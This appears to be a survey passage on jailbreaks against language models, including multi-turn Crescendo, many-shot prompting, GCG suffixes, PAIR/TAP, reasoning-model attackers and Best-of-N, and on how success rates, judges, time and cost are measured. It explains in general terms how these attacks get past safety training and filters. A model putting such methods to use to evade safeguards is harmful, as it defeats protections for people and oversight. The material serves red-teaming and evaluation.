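In Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker begins with a harmless question about a subject related to their goal. In each later message, the attacker builds on what the model has just written and asks for a little more, and may never state the goal. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who describe the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where someone who agrees to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

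Crescendo exploits the model's tendency to continue in line with recent text, especially its own. A filter that examines the user's messages one at a time detects little, because most of the harmful content is in the model's replies. Xu and colleagues add that safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges, so a long conversation is unlike most of what the model saw in that training. The attack depends on the system remembering the conversation, so it is harder to use against a model with no history or a very short context window.

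People first carried out Crescendo by hand, but another language model can now write the messages, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of this automated approach against a model trained with "circuit breakers", a method meant to interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The attacking model had up to ten turns per attempt and could go back up to ten times to try a different message. An automated judge scored 54.2% of the attempts as successful. The judge did not always agree with the researchers' definition of success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

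Multi-turn attacks have remained more effective than most. *THRD* (2026) lists several successors to Crescendo, including Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation at once, and X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and check the attack together. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ActorBreaker had the second-highest average success rate, at about 61%. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations, which reduced the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. The exceptions were translation and ActorBreaker, whose success fell by only 32% on one model and 46% on the other.

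Hong and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks, so GPT-5.2's average of 4.7% in their comparison does not measure how well the model withstands a long conversation.

### Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, the attacker fills a single message with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Anil and colleagues described the method in 2024, after developers had lengthened context windows enough to hold hundreds of examples. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so it does not depend on one company's training method.

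The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without a change to its parameters. People use it routinely, for instance by showing a model three correctly formatted invoices before asking for a fourth. A developer can't remove it without making the model much less useful.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect grows in a regular way. If n is the number of examples, the relationship is roughly

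−log P(harmful answer | n examples) ≈ C × n^(−α),

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the type of request. The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which falls toward zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. As an invented illustration, suppose α is 0.5 and the left side equals 4 with 16 examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. With 64 examples it falls to 2, and the probability rises to about 14%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced this power law on Llama-3.1-8B. The formula lets researchers estimate how a model would respond to more examples than its context window can hold.

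Later results are less regular. *PANDAS* (2025) tested a modified version of the attack on small open-weight models released after Anil and colleagues' work. With 64 examples, the modified attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B more than 60% of the time on all three sets of harmful requests. On some models, however, adding examples did not help, possibly because developers had trained those models against long prompts of this kind or because models of this size make poorer use of long inputs.

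An attacker may not need many examples. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a method that combined only eight examples with an automated search using the model's token probabilities averaged a 72.2% success rate on five small open-weight models.

### Images and audio

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text. An attacker can write a request inside an image, or alter an image in ways that people barely notice but that change how the model processes it. Both methods exploit mismatched generalisation, because safety training on text may not carry over to images with the same meaning.

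There is much less evidence on how well these attacks work than there is for text attacks. The comparative tests by Chu, Xu and Hong and their colleagues all used text attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in 932 papers into 507 types, 61 of which cross from one kind of input to another. One type, small alterations to images, contains 126 differently named attacks. Hiding a message in an audio file is only a placeholder in the taxonomy, since none of the papers mentioned it. HarmBench only partly covers attacks across input types.

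### How published taxonomies divide the field

Researchers have published several taxonomies of jailbreaks, and they differ mainly because they sort the attacks by different properties.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts attacks by | Where an attack with several features goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Attacker's access and method, with a separate list of the weaknesses exploited | Under every label that applies |
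| Xu and colleagues | Mechanism, in seven types | Under its dominant mechanism |
| Mia and colleagues | Part of an AI agent under attack, or search method if the attacker has the model's internals | Under its main target or search method |
| Iyer and colleagues | Attacker's goal and the layer of defence bypassed | In one cell of a 24-cell grid |
| NIST | How the attacker produces the prompt, then the failure exploited | Under the heading it illustrates |

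Researchers classify DrAttack in different ways. Hong and colleagues label its technique as decomposition, concealment of intent and exploitation of the model's behaviour, and add three more labels for the weaknesses it targets. Xu and colleagues give it one label, "strategy". Chu and colleagues call it obfuscation because it uses harmless-looking synonyms. Each description is correct, since the attack breaks up a request, changes its words and conceals its purpose.

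The NIST scheme comes closest to explaining handwritten attacks, because it divides them into those that use competing objectives and those that use mismatched generalisation. However, it places Crescendo under automated red-teaming, although a person can carry it out without software, and its list of techniques omits many-shot prompting. Iyer and colleagues' grid is more useful for finding gaps in testing. The three main benchmarks they examined cover at most six of its 24 cells, and HarmBench, the source of the requests in Xu and colleagues' tests, covers only attacks that aim at harmful output.

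Because attacks fit several categories, the results of comparing whole categories can change easily. In Hong and colleagues' tests on hosted models, attacks that transform the prompt appeared to have an advantage of 2.3 percentage points, but leaving out CodeChameleon turned this into a disadvantage of 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that strategy-based and multi-turn attacks work best could also depend on which attacks they chose, since they tested only one multi-turn method.

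### Why some successful attacks are easy to block

Chu and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt. One group, which they call heuristic, consists of automated attacks that start from a handwritten jailbreak and alter it until it works. The strongest of these, LAA, had an average success rate of 87% across the nine models tested and 55% on Llama 3.1, the most resistant model.

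Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens inputs, reduced LAA's success rate from 87% to zero and also stopped AIM and the two other popular handwritten prompts. Attacks that begin from the same few texts produce prompts that resemble one another and differ from ordinary messages, so a classifier can learn to spot them. The success rate of DrAttack, which does not start from a known jailbreak, fell only from 63% to 57%. DrAttack still succeeded 36% of the time when the researchers combined eight defences, while every attack based on a known prompt failed. Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers should give heuristic attacks lower priority.

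This result is good evidence against judging an attack only by its success on an unprotected model, but weaker evidence that defences can block attacks without rejecting many harmless requests. When Mia and colleagues tested a defence called Prompt Guard in their own system, it stopped every attack but also rejected all 250 harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal.

### When the model acts as an agent

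An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and often keeping notes. Techniques devised for chat also work on agents. Mia and colleagues ran nine established attacks on an agent without added defences, and on average 34% of attempts succeeded. One of the nine, CodeChameleon, succeeded in 62% of attempts.

The attacker also has more places to put the input, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. An agent's memory lets an attack take effect later. In MINJA, for example, the attacker sends only ordinary queries, but the agent stores misleading content from them and retrieves it during a later task. Splitting a goal into parts also becomes more dangerous, because the parts can be actions. Another attack, STAC, chains tool operations to produce a harmful result.

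The definition of a successful attack has to cover more than harmful answers. Iyer and colleagues found that attacks that require the model to act, rather than only write, grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026. An output classifier that withholds dangerous text can't undo an email the agent has already sent. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's final answer could be safe even though its plan, stored memory or tool use had become unsafe.

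Tests of agents still leave out many handwritten techniques. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that Mia and colleagues used, is only in English and uses tools built for the test. It also excludes multi-turn attacks, which were among the most successful against chat models.

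## Automated search for jailbreaks

In an automated attack, a program searches for jailbreaks by generating candidate prompts, checking how close each one comes to working, and choosing what to try next. The main methods differ in how much information they use from a failed attempt. Gradient-guided search uses exact measurements from inside the model. Another method has an attacker model read the target's refusal and reword the request. Random variation produces new prompts without using the failed ones.

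### Gradient-guided search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string until the model is likely to begin a compliant answer. If x is the request, s the suffix and y* the opening words of such an answer, the program searches for the s that minimises

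L(s) = −log P(y* | x, s).

A lower L means a more likely opening. The program can work without the harmful answer itself because of the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues later measured. But some replies open agreeably and then contain nothing harmful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that scoring replies by their first words substantially overstates GCG's success.

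Searching over text is harder than searching over images. An attacker can change a pixel's colour by a tiny amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, but can only replace one token with another. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to identify roughly which replacement tokens look promising. It runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so the attacker has to run the search on an open-weight model.

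Zou and colleagues searched for a universal jailbreak, a single suffix that works on many harmful requests. For each of two small models, they tuned one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 35% for the best earlier method on the Llama model.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

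The suffixes also worked on some closed models. Zou and colleagues tuned several on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, and tested them with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% without a suffix. On Claude 2 the figure was only 2.1%.

The difference may arise partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's resulting similarity to GPT-3.5 helped the suffixes transfer.

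Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models' activations grouped the same harmless prompts together. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. The researchers then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks developed on the imitators transferred better to the original. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

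Refusal directions offer a more detailed explanation of why some suffixes transfer between models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models. The suffixes that transferred best pushed a model's activations furthest away from its refusal direction. Requests that activated this direction only weakly were also easier to unblock, while similarity in meaning between two requests made little difference. Arditi and colleagues had already seen a suffix suppress the refusal signal in one model, and these results link that suppression to transfer.

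Suffixes transfer between models much less reliably than the first results suggested. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open-weight models, using a more varied set of requests and a classifier to judge the answers. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Gemma-7B. Those tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't reliably work even on the 13-billion-parameter version. Models trained on comparisons between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, were far more resistant than models trained only to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They cautioned that OpenAI might have patched its models by then, and Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI and other developers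 before publishing.

Newer models have mostly resisted suffixes tuned on other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks were prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks may differ somewhat.

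In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) got better results by training a small model to generate new suffixes from 1,686 that GCG had found. At least one of several suffixes worked on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of those to GPT-4o. But both models are old, as are all the closed models on which these studies found high rates of transfer.

### Attacker models that propose and revise

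GCG's suffixes usually look like nonsense, and Meade and colleagues note that several proposed defences filter out such unnatural text. A language model can write prompts that read normally and improve them using only the target's replies.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model uses the answer and score to revise the prompt, and the process repeats until a prompt succeeds or the attempts run out. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several revisions at once, dropping the weak ones and developing the rest. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), TAP reaches success rates comparable to GCG's with far fewer queries.

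The results depend heavily on the attacker model. Hong and colleagues found in *SoK* that the same attack's success rate changed with a different assistant model, so a low score may reflect a poor attacker as much as a strong target. Mia and colleagues add that such attacks often need many queries and transfer poorly to strongly aligned models.

Training can improve the attacker considerably. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), reinforcement learning against GPT-5.6-Terra raised an attacker model's rate of success within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. The same attacker reached 7.3% against the more robust GPT-5.6-Sol, which it had not trained against. These attacks were also prompt injections, but the results suggest that testing a model with an attacker that has never trained against it can seriously understate the risk.

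The attacking model can also be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, cites models with only 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger ones.

### Reasoning models as autonomous attackers

PAIR and TAP need a program to organise the search. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether ordinary reasoning models could plan and carry out the attack by themselves.

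The researchers gave four attacker models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a harmful goal from a set of 70 and instructions for pursuing it through conversation, including suggested ways to persuade the target. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, planning in notes that the target couldn't see. PAIR shows the target each revised prompt in a new conversation, but these targets saw the whole conversation, so the attackers could escalate gradually, as in Crescendo. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, reserving 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

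For 68 of the 70 goals (97.14%), at least one conversation produced a reply with the top score. This figure pools ten replies from each of 36 pairings of attacker and target, so every goal had 360 chances to count as a success. It is not the success rate of an attack on a given model. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one of the four attackers a top-scoring reply for 90% of the goals, GPT-4o for 61%, o4-mini for 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%.

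The conversations clearly made a difference, because the targets rarely gave such replies when the researchers made the requests directly. Even DeepSeek-V3 did so for only 4% of them. Hagendorff and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning ability was responsible is less certain. In support of it, DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, obtained only four top-scoring replies out of 900 when used as the attacker, but they tested only this one model, on a subset of the goals. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, succeeded on only 13% of the goals across all targets. It often failed because it revealed its tactics or began trying to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

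Hagendorff and colleagues also describe jailbreaking as now accessible to non-experts. But a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work in their tests, and they developed their full instructions through extensive testing. A non-expert could easily reuse such instructions but might struggle to write them, and the researchers have not published theirs. When they added a fixed reminder to refuse to each message the target received, DeepSeek-R1's average peak score fell from 4.0 to 2.6. They did not measure how the reminder affected harmless requests.

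### Repeated random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced Best-of-N, an attack in which a program makes random superficial changes to a harmful request, for example to its capitalisation, and sends up to N versions until one gets a harmful answer. The attack involves no persuasion or planning. It also works with images, by varying the appearance of the written request, and with speech, by varying features such as pitch and speed.

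Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once, unaltered, 41% after 100 altered versions of each, and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% after 10,000. Images were less effective than text on the same models, while spoken requests succeeded 59% to 87% of the time on four models that accept audio. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand, but counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

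Best-of-N works because a model's answers are partly random and small changes in the input shift the odds of a refusal. Repeating the unaltered request also succeeds occasionally, but in a comparison on three models, altered versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often over 500 tries. Successful prompts produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when sent again, so a success is often partly luck and the same wording may not work reliably.

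Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of tries roughly according to a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of N tries worked, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. As an invented example, let a be 3 and b be 0.3. After one try, −log(ASR) is 3, so the success rate is e^(−3), or about 5%. Each tenfold increase in tries halves −log(ASR), because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. After 100 tries it has fallen to 0.75, which gives a success rate of 47%, and after 10,000 tries it is 0.19, which gives 83%.

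If every try on every request had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99%. The power law gives a lower figure because requests differ in difficulty, even if the tries on any one request are independent. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 4 succeed on every try, 46 succeed on 2% of tries and 50 succeed on one try in 10,000. The average success rate for a single try is still about 5%, but the easy requests succeed on the first try and can't raise the total after that, while the hardest need thousands of tries.

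| Tries per request | Power law with a = 3, b = 0.3 | Every request at 5% per try | Mixture of easy and hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 47% | 99% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 83% | Almost 100% | 82% |

Real requests show a similar spread in success rates. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one group of requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a long tail rarely succeeded, and many requests never did in 100 tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) agrees that averaging over different success rates can produce power laws, but disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean one. For instance, any finite test set has a hardest request, so the curve must bend once only the last few requests remain.

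The formula is still useful as an approximation. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they underestimated it for the models that were easiest to break. The formula also implies that every request will eventually succeed, but the data don't support extrapolating that far.

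### What automation changes

Automation replaces most of the human work in each attack with computing. For example, 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues about $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. An attacker can also run a compute-intensive search once and reuse the results. Rajput and Subramanyam's generator produces suffixes in 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for the strongest earlier generator. Combining methods can also reduce the number of tries needed. Adding many-shot prompting to Best-of-N cut it from about 6,000 to 274 for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, these figures are for models without a product's account monitoring, which could readily detect thousands of failed harmful requests from one account.

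Automated search also reduces the skill an attacker needs. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested programs that learn which of a collection of known jailbreaks to use. After the researchers removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks and left only the ten worst, these programs still averaged about 50% success across 15 models, compared with about 20% for a method that chose without learning. An attacker with a mediocre collection could therefore do fairly well without knowing which prompts work. People still have to invent the jailbreaks, and the programs can't help if no jailbreak in the collection works on the target.

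Developers and outside testers can use the same tools. Hong and colleagues list open-source testing kits such as garak and PyRIT, which let a tester run many known attacks and repeat them whenever a model changes. The power law can also help testers estimate what an attacker with a larger budget might achieve. But a short test can miss rare failures. In the invented mixture above, a 100-try test of a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would produce no harmful answers 99% of the time.

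## How the success and cost of a jailbreak are measured

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer:

ASR = requests that a judge scores as harmfully answered ÷ all requests tested.

The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. The formula doesn't specify which requests the researchers choose, how many times they try each one, what access they have or how strict the judge is. Two careful studies can therefore report 5% and 95% for the same attack on the same model. The number of tries alone could account for that gap. If every try had an independent 5% chance of working, 59 tries per request would raise the rate from 5% to 95%, although the Best-of-N results suggest that real requests would need more.

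### Requests, tries and access

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two automated attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 55 kinds of harmful request. The attacks succeeded in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation and in none involving the development of software exploits.

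Some test sets also contain requests that a model would answer without any attack, which inflates the apparent effect of the jailbreak. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark that addresses this by testing a system with and without attacks, using the same criteria both times. A related problem is that some requests are harmful only because of their stated purpose. If an attacker asks how to get a gun but leaves out the plan to shoot into a crowd, the question becomes an ordinary one.

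Studies also count tries differently. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. For the company's own benchmarks, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026 this was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on biological weapons and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they understate the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed.

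A jailbreak's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. This method exploits shallow alignment and normally isn't available in a chat window.

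Longer conversations usually help the attacker, but not always. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which covers 15 models, the success rate against GPT-5.4 was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations of several turns. For all three of Amazon's Nova models, the multi-turn rate was lower than the single-message rate. Model settings also matter. The multi-turn rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

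### How judges decide what counts

The simplest method is to search for refusal phrases and count any reply without them as a success. Zou and colleagues used it to evaluate their GCG attack. A vague lecture on the history of poisons would pass this test, even though it wouldn't help anyone poison someone. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods used to judge seven well-known attacks and finds little agreement. Some teams asked a language model whether the reply responded to the request, while others asked a model to score how badly the reply broke OpenAI's usage policy.

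StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, grades usefulness as well as compliance. Its judge checks whether the model refused, then how specific and convincing the answer is. A model that agrees to help but offers only generalities therefore gets a low score. Huang and colleagues object that jailbreaks often fill replies with irrelevant material, such as dialogue from a story, and that this can distort the scores.

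Their own system, JailMeter, removes this material before judging. One model divides the reply into chunks and another selects the chunks that bear on the original harmful question. Two more models score the selection from 0 to 1 for relevance (s_rel) and conciseness (s_con), and the system combines their scores:

quality = s_rel − β × (1 − s_con).

The constant β sets the penalty for leaving in irrelevant text. The system revises its selection until the quality stops improving or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A final model then judges only the selected evidence.

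JailMeter agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 replies. The researchers had already removed obvious refusals, which almost any judge labels correctly. All the replies came from one older model, GPT-4o mini, so accuracy on current models could be lower. The human labelers also judged whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, but did not require it to be correct. MLCommons recommends checking a judge separately on each family of attacks, because it found that a good overall score can hide systematic blind spots.

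### Whether a jailbroken model still gives correct answers

A jailbroken model may comply fully with a request and still give bad instructions. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues called the loss of accuracy after a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". They trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where correct answers are easy to verify, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. They found that jailbreaks could make models less accurate.

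Even a modest loss of accuracy could matter in a long project. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 80% per step, the model completes the task only about 11% of the time. The attack success rate could be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues doubt that mathematics and biology questions represent real malicious requests well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality caused by a jailbreak, disappears as models become more capable. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak to make their strongest models' answers worse. But for older and weaker models, a high success rate may overstate how much useful help an attacker got.

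### A five-judge test of Claude models

Franco's study shows how much the judging rule can change a result. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source testing toolkit, to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. A scoring model picked out apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four of the five called the reply harmful.

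Two attacks, TAP's tree search and PAP's persuasion, ran in full against all three models. The table shows how their combined success rate depends on how many judges had to agree.

| Judges who had to agree | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
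| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant model under every rule, but the least resistant was Opus 4.8 under the most lenient rules and Fable 5.1 under the stricter ones. Results also depended on the judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the replies it examined and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%, so a study using only one judge could have reported a rate three times as high as a study of the same replies using another.

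Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed replies and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A keyword judge would have scored many of these as failed jailbreaks. However, nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgement on a large scale, and the panel never received the harmful replies that the first scoring model missed.

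Fable 5 returned no text to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent strength against TAP came from declining to engage. That strength still counts, since every request was harmful and returning no text was a safe response. It would be a serious drawback if the model also returned no text to harmless requests, which the study didn't test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

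Persuasion alone worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. This suggests that the update made the model easier to persuade, but Franco also switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests. Without a rerun of Fable 5 against the new attacker, it is uncertain how much easier Fable 5.1 is to persuade.

### Measuring the time an attack takes

Success rates become less informative when a model resists almost every ready-made attack, because the difficulty of inventing one that works then matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute has therefore recorded how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute's team, compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The team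 had still broken every system it had tested.

Davies called time a rough measure, and the comparison has limits. It covers only two models, and the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew, so part of the increase reflects the loss of that attack. But the attackers were also improving, so an hour of their work probably achieved more against the second model than it would have six months earlier. The figures also describe specialists, and a beginner might need much longer or never succeed.

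One team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful subjects. Across the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. This variation helps explain why a developer can report strong safeguards on the same day that users post successful jailbreaks.

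Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically bring better safeguards, but weaker evidence about what does, because the contest didn't vary companies' spending.

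*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release about the Institute's wider review of models released up to October 2025, also reports that safeguards are improving but every tested system is vulnerable. In February 2026 the Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours a person spends are a less complete measure of the effort required.

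### Putting a price on a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They collected 67 simple techniques, mostly from research papers and public forums, that a program could combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

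The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per subject. They tried the attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, then tested those that passed the second round on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in the full set for any one subject.

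| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of a first find, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |

The last column leaves out biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak in that subject for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested.

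The two cost columns answer different questions. The average is the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It is the source of the widely quoted result that both weaker models broke for under $300. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. The other estimate allows for this and is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

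About one in 16 random attacks was universal for Grok 4.5, compared with one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost estimate assumes that the attacker discards weak candidates after a few attempts. Without that step, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank the same either way, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

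The $14,200 figure is a statistical floor. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks in the collection would. Timm and colleagues calculated what a search would cost if the true share were that high. Testing more attacks without success would have raised the floor, even with no change to the models. The floor applies only to random searches of this collection. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including the kind Franco used, because these cost too much to run at this scale.

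Errors by the automated judge may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. In a check against 600 human labels, it wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because ten universal biology jailbreaks were found with the same judge in an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in the newer models is weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that the error rates don't affect the comparison between models.

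### From test results to real harm

FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, while Franco's drew 620 confirmed harmful replies from it. These results are compatible because the tests differed. Franco let the attacks adapt to each request and included many milder subjects. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where the two main attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 0.28% in cybersecurity. FAR.AI looked for one fixed technique that would work on most requests about weapons or hacking, which is closer to what someone would need for a long and dangerous project.

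Franco argues that, with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate means a steady stream of harmful output. But these rates come from prompts that software designed to break the model, and most users don't send such prompts. Estimating the number of harmful replies would require knowing how many people attack the system and how persistently. Estimating the harm would also require knowing whether the replies were correct and how much they increased what the attacker could do. None of these studies measured that increase, which is one reason developers rate a jailbreak's severity separately from its success rate.

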